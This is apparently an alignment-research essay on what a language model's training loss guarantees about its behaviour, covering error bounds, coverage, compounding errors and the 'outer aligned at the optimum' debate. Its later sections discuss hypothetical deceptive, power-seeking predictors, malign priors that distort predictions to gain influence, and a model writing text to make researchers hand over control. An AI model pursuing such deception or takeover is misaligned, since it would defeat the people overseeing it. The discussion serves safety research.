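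The trained one-layer transformers matched the modified equations in detail. The equations predicted how attention faded with distance and which geometric pattern the internal activations would form, a pattern different from that of the exact beliefs. In deeper networks, later layers refined the result. The simpler predictor here is the optimal algorithm with one step replaced by something the architecture can do, rather than an average over contexts the model confuses or an unrelated shortcut.

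### The best guess given what a model knows

Nobody can write down the candidate algorithms for large language models, so people who want to predict the models' behaviour need rougher methods. One rule of thumb comes from the discussion under *Four usages of loss in AI*, a blog post by an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout. The post criticises loose talk about models that "want" a low loss. A commenter from the Alignment Research Center took TurnTrout to be proposing that people should reason about how each training step shapes a model. The commenter replied that people should show the value of this approach by using it to predict existing language models better than rival approaches do.

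TurnTrout asked what the rivals were, and the commenter described one. The commenter's approach was to treat GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as having certain knowledge and reasoning abilities. Its predicted output on a new input is then the best guess about the next token that someone with that knowledge and those abilities could make if the input came from the training text. The commenter thought that this generally works well, and that many apparent errors make sense on a closer look at the training text, but offered it only as a way of making a best guess and didn't claim that models always behave like this.

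The controlled experiments largely support the rule. A transformer that can do ridge regression but has not stored 10,000 lists of numbers makes the best guess it can. The n-gram stages also fit the rule if "knowledge" means the statistics of short sequences.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides a harder test because it collects tasks on which capable models fail in odd ways. One task is to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was improbable.

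The rule explains this if GPT-4 decodes letters unreliably, because the less reliable the decoding is, the more the best guess depends on which text is probable. Suppose GPT-4's reading of the cipher favours a rare word over a similar common one by 3 to 1, but the common word is 20 times more frequent in such sentences. The combined odds favour the common word by 20 to 3, so it is the best guess, though it is wrong whenever the message contains the rare word. If the reading were reliable enough to favour the rare word by 999 to 1, the combined odds would favour the rare word by about 50 to 1.

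McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. It was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. The rule predicts this for a more reliable but imperfect decoder. Both GPT-4 and o1 had training beyond next-token prediction, so neither model's results isolate the effect of the prediction stage. The o1 results also do not show how strong the effect is in the models of 2026.

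The rule explains less well the other main finding of the 2023 study, that models do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. GPT-4 was much better at ciphers with a shift of 13, which is popular on the internet, than at ciphers with most other shifts. Saying that it had the ability for the first and lacked it for the others only restates the result. To predict the difference in advance, one has to estimate which abilities training will have produced. The commenter conceded this and proposed basing the estimate on how complicated an ability is and how much it improves prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues' account describes a trade-off between the same two factors.

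Some failures do not fit the picture of a fixed stock of knowledge. In Guo and colleagues' Qwen experiment, most of the answers with the highest loss came from prompts with a blank to fill in, such as "Above Nimbusglade floats". The model was more likely to continue these with a question mark, although it answered the same questions correctly in other wordings. Howe and Wingate's model likewise answered questions about invented people but could rarely complete their biographies. A person who knew these facts would use them in either format. To make the rule fit these failures, one would have to describe the model's knowledge separately for each format, which would make the description nearly as long as a list of the model's answers.

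## What a low loss guarantees about the text a model writes

To predict a model's output from its knowledge, we first have to estimate that knowledge. The model's loss is easier to obtain, and we can use it to prove some statements about the text the model writes, whatever algorithm it has learned. These guarantees are weak for long texts and close to worthless for rare situations. Models often do much better than these guarantees imply, for reasons the loss does not capture.

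### A guarantee that shrinks with length

Suppose every real text has some property G, such as correct syntax in a collection of working computer programs. The research note *PCFG vs LLM* derives a lower bound on how often a model trained on such texts produces text with property G.

Let P be the distribution of whole real texts and Q the model's distribution. Let g be the probability that a text from the model has property G, and let Q_G be the model's distribution over texts with G, rescaled to add up to one. Every real text S has property G, so Q(S) = g · Q_G(S). Therefore

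KL(P||Q) = −log g + KL(P||Q_G) ≥ −log g

and so

g ≥ exp(−KL(P||Q))

The divergence is between distributions over whole texts, so by the chain rule it equals the sum of the model's expected excess losses on the individual tokens. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy floor has a divergence of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that length, the guarantee is only that at least exp(−10), or about 0.005%, of the model's texts have the property, so almost all of them could lack it.

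| Excess loss per token (nats) | Guarantee for 100 tokens | Guarantee for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.16 | 0.00001% | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸ % |

The last row uses the excess that the corrected scaling law gives for Chinchilla.

A model does as badly as the bound allows only if KL(P||Q_G) is zero, which means that the texts it writes with G have exactly the same proportions as real texts. Limited models also make errors that add to the loss without producing texts that lack G. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a model that confuses two contexts has an excess loss of 0.286 nats per prediction, all of it from giving acceptable tokens the wrong proportions. After 1,000 such predictions the bound guarantees practically nothing, yet every token the model writes is still an A or a B.

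The note hypothesizes that the share of grammatical text rises faster than the bound during training, perhaps in a sudden jump. It proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results. Models typically do better than the bound for Chinchilla, which would permit a model that never completes a grammatical page. The measured distortions show that some of the excess loss does go to garbled text.

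The derivation also requires all real text to have the property. Human text contains errors, lies and cruelty, so even a loss equal to the entropy floor would not guarantee that the model's text is free of them.

### Documents too rare to affect the average

Now take a kind of document that makes up one in a million of the training texts, such as records of an administrator who discovers unsupervised access to a power grid. Suppose that a model gives each of these documents a log probability 100 nats too low, which means a probability about 10⁴³ times too small. The average loss rises by

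10⁻⁶ × 100 = 0.0001 nats per document

If documents have 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0000001 nats per token. The standard error of Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the entropy floor is 300,000 times larger. Comparing two models directly on the same test set is more precise, but a set of 100,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such document.

A model with an error of 100 nats can behave completely differently from the real author. The error could come from just five decisions, if the model gives the author's choice a probability of two in a billion at each one and is therefore nearly certain to write something else.

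If a kind of document has frequency w and the average divergence per document is D, the divergence on that kind can be as large as D/w. With D = 10 nats and w = one in a million, the limit is 10 million nats. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats on such documents, the average across all documents would have to be below 0.0000001 nats, which no model approaches.

The loss therefore barely constrains rare but important conduct. A model may still handle it well, because rare documents share language, facts and many patterns of behaviour with common ones. That depends on how the model generalises, which a loss averaged over mostly common text does not measure.

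### Coverage and later training

A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time is a poor assistant but a useful starting point for further training. If a program can check the answers, 300 samples will include a correct one about 95% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study whether next-token training gives good responses enough probability for this to work. For a prompt x and a real response y, with true probability p(y|x) and model probability q(y|x), they define

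Cov_N = probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

where x and y come from the training distribution. Cov_N is the share of real responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so low values are good. If Cov₁₀₀ is 2%, the model underestimates 2% of real responses by a factor of 100 or more.

KL divergence is the average of log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)], while coverage (Cov_N) measures how often this quantity reaches log N. A few extreme cases can make the average enormous but hardly affect the frequency. If the error on one-in-a-million documents grew from 100 nats to a million, their contribution to the divergence would grow 10,000-fold, while their contribution to Cov_N would stay at one in a million.

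Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that lands heads on average once in 1,000 flips. Suppose a model learns the bias from 500 flips. About 61% of the time, none of those flips lands heads, so the model that fits the data best gives heads a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is then infinite, although the only future flips it fails to cover are the 0.1% that land heads.

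A low divergence does imply good coverage, through the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e)

for N above e. This bound is too loose to be of much use for long responses. With a divergence of 10 nats, it guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10% only when N is about 7 × 10⁴³.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a better guarantee for the model that makes n training examples most probable. For N ≥ 8, with a probability of at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

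Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) · [log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [log 𝒩(c · log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

Here 𝒩(*a*) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within *a* nats on every response, c is a constant, and ε is chosen to minimize the first bracket. The first term shrinks as N grows. Neither term contains the response length or the largest possible error, although 𝒩(*a*) can depend on length.

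The proof uses the fact that if a model gives some real responses less than 1/N of their true probability, each such response in the training set lowers the model's log-likelihood by about log N nats relative to the true distribution. The model could make up for this only by fitting other examples better than the true distribution does, and it can gain only a limited amount that way by chance. A model with poor coverage therefore cannot have the highest likelihood. The proof works the same whether each failure lowers the log-likelihood by log N nats or by infinitely many, which is why coverage can improve faster with data than cross-entropy does.

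The divergence has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models in which, for responses of H tokens, the divergence is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task with lengths of 8, 16 and 24. The final divergence grew in proportion to length, while Cov₁₆ stayed about the same. Coverage sometimes worsened during training while the divergence kept falling.

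Coverage matters most directly for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives good responses at least about 1/N of the probability they have in the data, roughly N samples are enough to find one. Reinforcement learning has a similar requirement, since it can only reinforce good responses that the model produces. Chen and colleagues prove the link for best-of-N sampling but say that coverage's role in reinforcement learning is less well understood.

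The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, which is false for a limited model of natural text. Without this assumption, coverage may depend on the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution and any model in the class, although the preprint proves better results for convex classes. The theorem also covers only the model that exactly maximizes the likelihood. In a simplified linear setting, ordinary gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens as sequences get longer, and rescaling the gradients removes this dependence on length.

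Good coverage also does not prevent a model from writing bad text. Suppose a model puts half its probability on nonsense and halves the probability of every real response. Its Cov_N is zero for every N above 2, though half of what it writes is nonsense. A later stage that can recognise good responses could still use this model, but it would not be usable for someone who reads one response at a time.

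### Tests that fail to recognise a model's text

A stricter requirement is that no test can tell the model's text from real text. Cao and Vempala's *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers tests that read the start of a real document and the next k tokens, either real or model-written, then output 0 or 1. For example, a test might output 1 when a calculation contains a mistake. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and how often it does so for the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents.

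If the model's excess loss per token is D, any such test has an advantage of at most

√(k · D/2)

With D = 0.01 nats, this bound is 22 percentage points for a window of 10 tokens. At 200 tokens it reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out. Unlike the exp(−KL) bound, it also applies to properties that only some real text has.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem applies even when the loss is not near the entropy floor. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often for the model's text than for real text, with advantage α. Multiplying the model's probability of every k-token block that the test flags by e^(−α), then rescaling, improves the model. Doing this for non-overlapping blocks lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A somewhat larger network can contain both the old model and the test, so it can make this correction itself.

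This gives a way to rule out tests without knowing what they are. Suppose a network of one size and a slightly larger one are each trained to the lowest loss they can reach. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/(4k), no test within a chosen size limit has an advantage above ε against the smaller network, because adding that test would have lowered the loss further. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the loss can fall by this much at most about 43,000 times. Picking the starting size at random from about ten times that many sizes therefore gives at least a 90% chance that the drop is below the threshold, after training only two networks.

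The required network size grows with k, the size of the tests and 1/ε, but not with the length of the documents. This improves on bounds that depend on the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, which nobody can measure.

But the theorem's assumptions are far from practice. It covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, whereas most language models today are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the true distribution for each network size, and leaves open how much data this takes. The tests must also be recurrent networks, with limited size and running time. The model may need time exponential in k, because the construction goes through every possible block of k tokens. Cao and Vempala expect this to be unavoidable for some text, such as lists of prime factors, which are easy to check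 but hard to predict.

The definition limits what the theorem implies about behaviour in two ways. The advantage is an average over real documents, so a test that detects misconduct in only one document in a million has an advantage of at most one in a million. Each window also follows a real prefix, so the model reads at most k tokens of its own output, and the theorem does not cover the thousandth token of a text the model wrote alone.

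### Three ways to differ at equal loss

*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry et al., 2024) describes three cases in which models with the same or nearly the same test loss behave differently.

Their first case concerns prompts that never occur in the training distribution. They trained transformers on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in that distribution, and how a model continues it doesn't affect the loss. A model can still continue it so that the numbers of a's and b's are equal.

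After ordinary training, models followed the first rule on 43.7% of such prompts, on average over 20 random seeds, up from zero before training. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two other kinds of model with an extra loss term, which taught one kind to follow the rule on these prompts and the other to break it. All three kinds reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule. The group attributes the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

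The second case is in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Xie and colleagues proved that the optimal predictor for a certain mixture of hidden Markov models learns in context once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues later proved that, for any ε above zero and any sufficiently long prompt, there is another predictor that is within a KL divergence of ε of the optimal one but gives the wrong answer to that prompt.

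Their construction changes the optimal predictor only after a few prompts, where it swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. Suppose these prompts make up one in a billion texts, and the two answers have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The swap adds 1.76 nats of loss on those answers but less than two billionths of a nat per text on average. The calculation is the same as for rare documents, but people use prompts full of worked examples all the time, far more often than such prompts appear in the training text. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and gives no reason to expect training to find it.

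In the third case, models make identical predictions in every context but have different parameters, so they can respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one that made the same predictions. Ordinary training of the larger network led to a different solution with the same loss. This solution was flatter, meaning that small changes to its parameters raised the loss less. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of the two solutions differed by 10%.

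These cases are consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem. The first two concern prompts that are absent or nearly absent from the average that the theorem uses, and the third concerns what happens after the predictions change. The cases also do not show that trained models behave arbitrarily, since the models that ignored the rule in the first case needed special training to do so. A low loss is compatible with many kinds of behaviour, but the architecture, the training method and the rest of the data narrow the range.

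### Errors that build up in a model's own text

During training, a language model predicts each token from the preceding text in the training data. When it writes, it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias."

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used it in 2023 to argue that autoregressive language models are "doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he proposed a different architecture in their place. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with a probability of

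(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token, independently of the other tokens, it has a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error and a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000. Halving the error rate only about doubles the length the model can write with the same chance of making no errors.

LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, is the worst case of the exp(−KL) bound. Suppose a model puts a share e of its probability at every step on tokens the true distribution never produces, and otherwise matches that distribution. Its divergence is then −log(1 − e) per token, so over n tokens exp(−KL) equals (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun therefore treats the worst case that a given loss allows as if it were typical.

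Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Allowing for recovery changes the result. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of getting back on track at each later step, it is off track about 5% of the time, however long the text. Recovery is possible in an essay or a proof that the model can correct as it goes, but not in a task where a single wrong step is final.

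A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objected that text drifting away from the training distribution is unusual but not necessarily incoherent or false.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few key tokens carry most of the risk. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and propose

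P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate on all other tokens, approaches zero. With 90 key tokens in 1,000 and an error rate of 1% on each, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a text of 10,000 tokens is correct only 0.01% of the time, so the decay is still exponential. To avoid this, k must grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume as a hypothesis. Their paper is a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has measured its three quantities together.

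Errors can grow with text length when a model has limited capacity. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare distributions over whole texts by Hellinger distance, which limits how much lower the model's text can score than real text, on average, on any quality measure between 0 and 1. If the model class contains the true distribution, this distance shrinks with more training data at a rate that does not depend on text length. If it does not, next-token training can miss the best model in the class even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some model in the class has a squared distance of at most ε² for texts of H tokens, but training returns another whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² · H until it reaches a constant.

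The best predictor in a limited class can therefore produce much worse text than another model in that class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a loss over individual tokens has this problem in the worst case. A method that compares whole texts avoids it, but takes too much computation to use in practice.

Measurements on base models, which are trained only to predict text, show a drift. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy of next-token predictions rises as an LSTM or GPT-2 continues its own text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that, for models of the GPT-2 era, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is a poor guide to such drift because it averages the errors a model makes when continuing real text.

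Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the entropy measurement on 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples in each setting. Loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while entropy on the models' own text rose. The earlier rescaling argument showed that a model's entropy can equal its loss on real contexts, but the entropy can still move away from that loss when the model conditions on its own output.

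Larger models drifted almost as much as small ones when they wrote prose. The gap between entropy and loss scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so ten times the parameters reduced the gap by about 11% for prose and by half for code.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of derailment, in which a text goes off track when the language model writes something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item with rank i is proportional to 1/i^a, the chance of writing such an item is proportional to m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. The exponent a was about 1 for prose, so the chance falls extremely slowly as the training data grows. For code it was 1.5, and ten times the data would cut the chance by more than half. The theory matches the measurements fairly well, but they cover only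 three data sets, and the exponents differed between model families.

Chat models can write long, coherent answers despite this drift. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, entropy had become too low. Such models avoid drift partly because they have lost some of the variety that cross-entropy training preserved.

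A model has less room to recover from a mistake when a task requires an exact answer. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models long, repetitive problems to solve without tools. The models had to shift every letter in a string by one place, add long numbers or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted only if all of it was right.

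Independent errors would make accuracy fall exponentially with length, and the data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then collapsed, at a length that varied from 7 to 344 steps between combinations. One formula that fits this pattern is exp(−b · N · aᴺ⁻¹), where N is the number of steps. With b = 0.001 and a = 1.05, accuracy is 95% at 20 steps, 58% at 50 and almost zero at 100. Independent errors with the same accuracy at 20 steps would give 88% at 50 steps and 78% at 100.

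On these tasks, LeCun's formula was therefore too optimistic. Hou and colleagues do not identify the cause. Earlier mistakes could make later ones more likely, but longer problems also have longer inputs, which could make every step harder even if earlier mistakes had no effect. LeBrun and colleagues found disproportionately large errors on long sentences, but their results do not identify the cause either, because their models scored sentences they were given instead of continuing from their own mistakes.

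*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes. Its experiments gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context, and increasing model size alone did not remove the effect. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect and allowed much longer tasks. Small gains in accuracy per step also make much longer tasks possible. Even if errors are independent, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step increases the task length that a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

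## What "outer aligned at the optimum" says about models short of it

A low loss is compatible with many kinds of behaviour, but alignment researchers often judge a training objective by an ideal model that minimises it exactly. They do this when they call an objective "outer aligned at the optimum". Even if a perfect predictor of human text would be safe, any conclusion about an existing language model's behaviour would need a further premise linking the two, because every existing model still has a loss above the entropy floor.

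### A definition that covers only perfect models

Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who introduced the phrase "outer aligned at the optimum", used it for a loss function whose optimal models are all at least trying to do what people want. He restated the idea in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), where an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead to actions that people judge bad or dangerous. A footnote explains that perfect training and infinite data mean that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters.

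The definition has the form of a conditional:

for every model M, if M performs optimally, then M is aligned

A trained language model does not perform optimally, so the conditional is true of it whether it is aligned or not.

Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* gives a short proof based on the same logic. Inner alignment concerns whether a trained model pursues its training objective. Suppose training produces a model with harmful aims. Either the model is optimal, in which case the objective is not outer aligned, or training failed to optimise fully. So if the objective is outer aligned, every inner alignment failure comes from imperfect optimisation. The proof is valid, but all language models are imperfectly optimised, so it puts no limit on how common or serious such failures are.

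Commenters on Hubinger's original definition asked whether it should refer to a particular class of models. Hubinger replied that he had used the class of all functions to keep the definition general, though he admitted that this class was too large. With a narrower class, such as transformers of a given size, the optimum would be the best reachable predictor, and the definition would apply to something much closer to a real model. But that predictor would still blend contexts it cannot tell apart and write hashes that don't match their plaintexts. Nobody could then argue that it is aligned just because it matches human text, and its alignment would need a separate argument for every model size.

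### Certainty about each token or its true probability

Hubinger's footnote is ambiguous for cross-entropy loss. The lowest possible loss on a single data point is zero, which a model reaches only by giving the actual next token a probability of one. The prediction optimum, which gives each token its true probability and is often uncertain, has the lowest possible average loss. In a lottery, the first sense of optimal would require a model to give the winning numbers a probability of one before the draw, while the second requires only a uniform guess.

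A critic of the definition illustrated the problem with medical scans. If a model could see infinitely many scans, some patients with cancer would have scans identical to those of patients without it. No predictor that sees only the scan can be right about all of them. If 30% of the patients with a certain scan have cancer, the best prediction is 30%, with an average loss of 0.61 nats. The best prediction also depends on where the scans come from. If only 5% of patients with that scan have cancer at the hospital that later uses the model, predicting 30% gives an average loss 0.20 nats above the minimum possible there, although that prediction was optimal in training.

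Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* mentions both readings for models that predict real events and suggests that the choice between them matters little. That may be true for judging the ideal model, but the choice greatly affects how far a real model falls short. For the 9.7-billion-parameter model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, the estimated shortfall is about 0.13 nats per byte if the ideal is the true probability, and the full loss of 0.446 nats per byte if the ideal is certainty. Most of the second shortfall would remain even if the model learned everything that the context reveals.

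True probabilities are also hard to define, because many of the prompts people give a language model never occurred in its training text. Without a distribution that covers these prompts, the optimal answers to them are undefined, and so is a model's distance from the optimum. Finnveden tried several ways of defining such a distribution for GPT-3. The best-defined option, in his view, though a contrived one, was to take all the ways history could have gone since some past date, keep those in which researchers trained the same model on the same data, and collect the text they held back for testing.

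### The table of memorised answers

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the footnote because a model encounters only a finite number of data points, so it could achieve optimal loss by memorising all the answers. He assumed that Hubinger meant every data point the model could encounter. Hubinger replied that this was stronger than he needed and harder to define, and that he required only optimal answers to every input the model actually receives, at any time. Another commenter under Hubinger's post thought this missed the point. A table of memorised answers would always have perfect loss, but it does not seem to be trying to do what anyone wants. If such a table is not intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned, because the table is always among the optimal models.

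The table is harmless as long as it covers every question that anyone asks. If it lacks the answer to one question in a million, its average loss hardly changes, as with errors on very rare documents. But its response to that question could be anything, including something disastrous, and the other entries don't make a good response more likely.

Unlike a table, a language model can often use what it learns from common questions to answer rare ones. This ability comes from how the model generalises, which the footnote excludes because Hubinger wanted researchers to be able to judge the objective separately. For a model short of the optimum, generalisation determines nearly everything the definition leaves open.

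### The dispute over malign priors

Finnveden's post disputes Hubinger's claim that proposed AI systems that rely on prediction are probably not outer aligned. Hubinger had argued that optimal prediction amounts to Bayesian inference with a universal prior, which treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly. Some researchers suspect that a universal prior is malign because its hypotheses might include simulated worlds whose inhabitants predict our data correctly for a while, then distort a prediction to gain influence over us.

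Finnveden replied that different universal priors give different predictions, so they can't all be optimal. A hypothesis that distorts a prediction to gain power makes it worse, so the predictor that does best on all the data it ever encounters cannot act against us. The danger comes from hypotheses that predict well during training and testing and turn harmful only after deployment. Finnveden classed this as an inner alignment problem, similar to the fear that training might produce a network with aims of its own.

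Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed and gave an argument he considered simpler. Solomonoff induction is a way of learning, whereas the definition concerns the optimum. With infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign in the usual sense. The worry is that malign hypotheses might take control after some finite amount of data, and then it no longer matters what would have happened with more.

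Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, gives the malign one a weight of 80% and the honest one 20%, and the two make identical predictions on all the training data. Even a trillion training tokens leave these weights unchanged. At the first token where the hypotheses differ, the honest one gives the actual token a probability of 90% and the malign one gives it 0.1%, so the learner's combined prediction is 18%. The odds then shift to 225 to 1 in favour of the honest hypothesis, and the learner is nearly optimal from then on, but this correction comes too late if one wrong prediction was enough to do the damage. We don't know whether real networks contain anything like a malign hypothesis, but the calculation applies to any two patterns of behaviour that training data cannot separate.

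Abram Demski questioned whether prediction is a well-defined target. He argued that choosing a loss function is not enough to define it, because the expected loss on unseen data also depends on a prior. Prediction with a particular prior may well not be outer aligned. Demski accepted that prediction seems outer aligned if the target is instead the average loss on the data the model will actually meet. He called this claim technically true but a weird thing to say, because it makes the whole difficulty of predicting unseen data part of inner alignment.

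In a reply to another commenter, Finnveden conceded that training need not reach the optimum. He wrote that solving inner alignment means finding a way to train an AI that does well enough on the chosen metric to be aligned, but he did not say how well that is. How useful the label "outer aligned at the optimum" is for a language model depends on that threshold, and on whether any level of loss short of the optimum can serve as one.

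### From nearly optimal to nearly aligned

The simplest way to extend a claim about the optimum to models short of it is to assume continuity. If the optimum is aligned, a model with slightly higher loss should be only slightly less aligned. This requires that a small excess loss can come with only a small change in whatever people care about.

That is provably true for some properties. If a model's excess loss per token is D, the frequency of any property over k tokens can differ from its frequency at the optimum by at most √(k · D/2), the bound from the discussion of tests on short stretches of text. This bound works for properties that people judge by their average over ordinary documents, but not for behaviour in very rare situations, which hardly affects the average loss, or on prompts outside the training distribution, where models with the same loss can behave differently.

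Current models are also so far from the optimum that the bound is informative only for very short stretches of text. Continuity might still hold in some looser way, but the loss alone gives no evidence of it.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful about language models than most writers on the subject, but even they don't rely on the loss alone. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, they write that developers who know only that they trained a model on prediction can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave in any way outside its training distribution. They say a capable language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that tries to minimise its loss, a deceptive agent that seeks power, or a predictive model of the world. Any of these could write good code and good summaries.

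Their hope rests on prediction being a simple objective, which they expect makes a model more likely to really pursue it than other goals it might be trained on. They also think what a model tries to predict matters at almost any level of ability. A person of ordinary intelligence who did their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be untrustworthy, and so would an AI of ordinary ability that did the same.

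This suggests a more plausible kind of continuity, in which a model keeps the right target and only becomes less accurate. But a limited network can also reach a similar loss with a different algorithm. Raventós and colleagues, for example, trained transformers that used ridge regression instead of the method that was optimal for their training tasks. Ridge regression happened to work better on new tasks, but a small difference in loss does not guarantee that a substitute will be benign.

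### Moving towards the optimum

One might argue that because training lowers the loss, it makes a model more like the aligned optimum, even if the model never reaches it. This assumes that every reduction in loss also improves alignment, or at least that alignment improves as loss falls over the range that real training covers.

Many different models have the same loss, however, and behaviour can get worse as loss falls. Suppose that learning to write persuasively lowers the average loss by 0.02 nats, that keeping track of which claims are true lowers it by 0.005 nats, and that both skills take up the same capacity. A model with room for only one lowers its loss more by learning persuasion. A weak model has neither skill and the optimum has both, but a model in between can persuade people of false claims. The numbers are invented, but the order follows from the rule that limited capacity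 goes first to whatever lowers the loss most.

Measurements also show that a falling loss does not improve everything at once. Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies of the same small model became less alike for a while as their losses fell, and Chen and colleagues found that coverage got worse while the divergence kept improving. A commenter under Hubinger's terminology post gave an opposite example, in which a system is safe because it is weak. A weak robot that wants to beat someone at chess concentrates on good moves, but a stronger one might find out how to drug its opponent's tea.

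It is also not certain which optimum a model approaches in training. In a comment under his post, Finnveden imagined that GPT-3 could write a string of text that would drive its researchers mad and make them hand over control of the world. If optimal means the lowest total loss over all of history, an optimal model might write that string and then feed itself easy questions. If optimal means correct on every word it is asked to predict, the model would not write the string, because it would be a wrong prediction.

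Finnveden argued that ordinary training selects for the second kind of optimum. If a certain wrong answer always leads to ten easy questions, training still makes that answer less likely each time the network gives it, so with enough data the answer should disappear. Shah tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, though he thought that an outer process that repeatedly adjusts the training settings could have the opposite effect. When a model trains on a fixed body of text, its predictions can't change the text that comes next, so a wrong prediction can't make later text easier. This is true only of training, and the model's behaviour after deployment still depends on how it generalises. Hubinger and colleagues likewise treat it as an assumption that a predictor chooses each output only for that output's accuracy.

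### Incentives beyond the human level

The debate over Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about a similar inference, this time about ability. Perfectly predicting hashes and news reports would take more than human ability, and Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about what this implies for models that will never predict perfectly.

In a later review of the post, one defender argued that the post's argument concerns the slope of the loss for a model with roughly human abilities, and that critics were looking at the wrong part of the loss curve. A model at that level could still lower its loss by getting better at inference, so the training objective still favours improvement.

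Jan Kulveit, who wrote the long critique comparing language models with brains, had replied that one can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would "like" it to do. In the review he again accepted the claim about incentives and objected only to the comparison of difficulty.

The two positions are compatible. A slope means that a better model would have a lower loss, but training may not find that model, or the network may lack the capacity to represent it. For new hashes, there is no slope to follow beyond the uniform guess.

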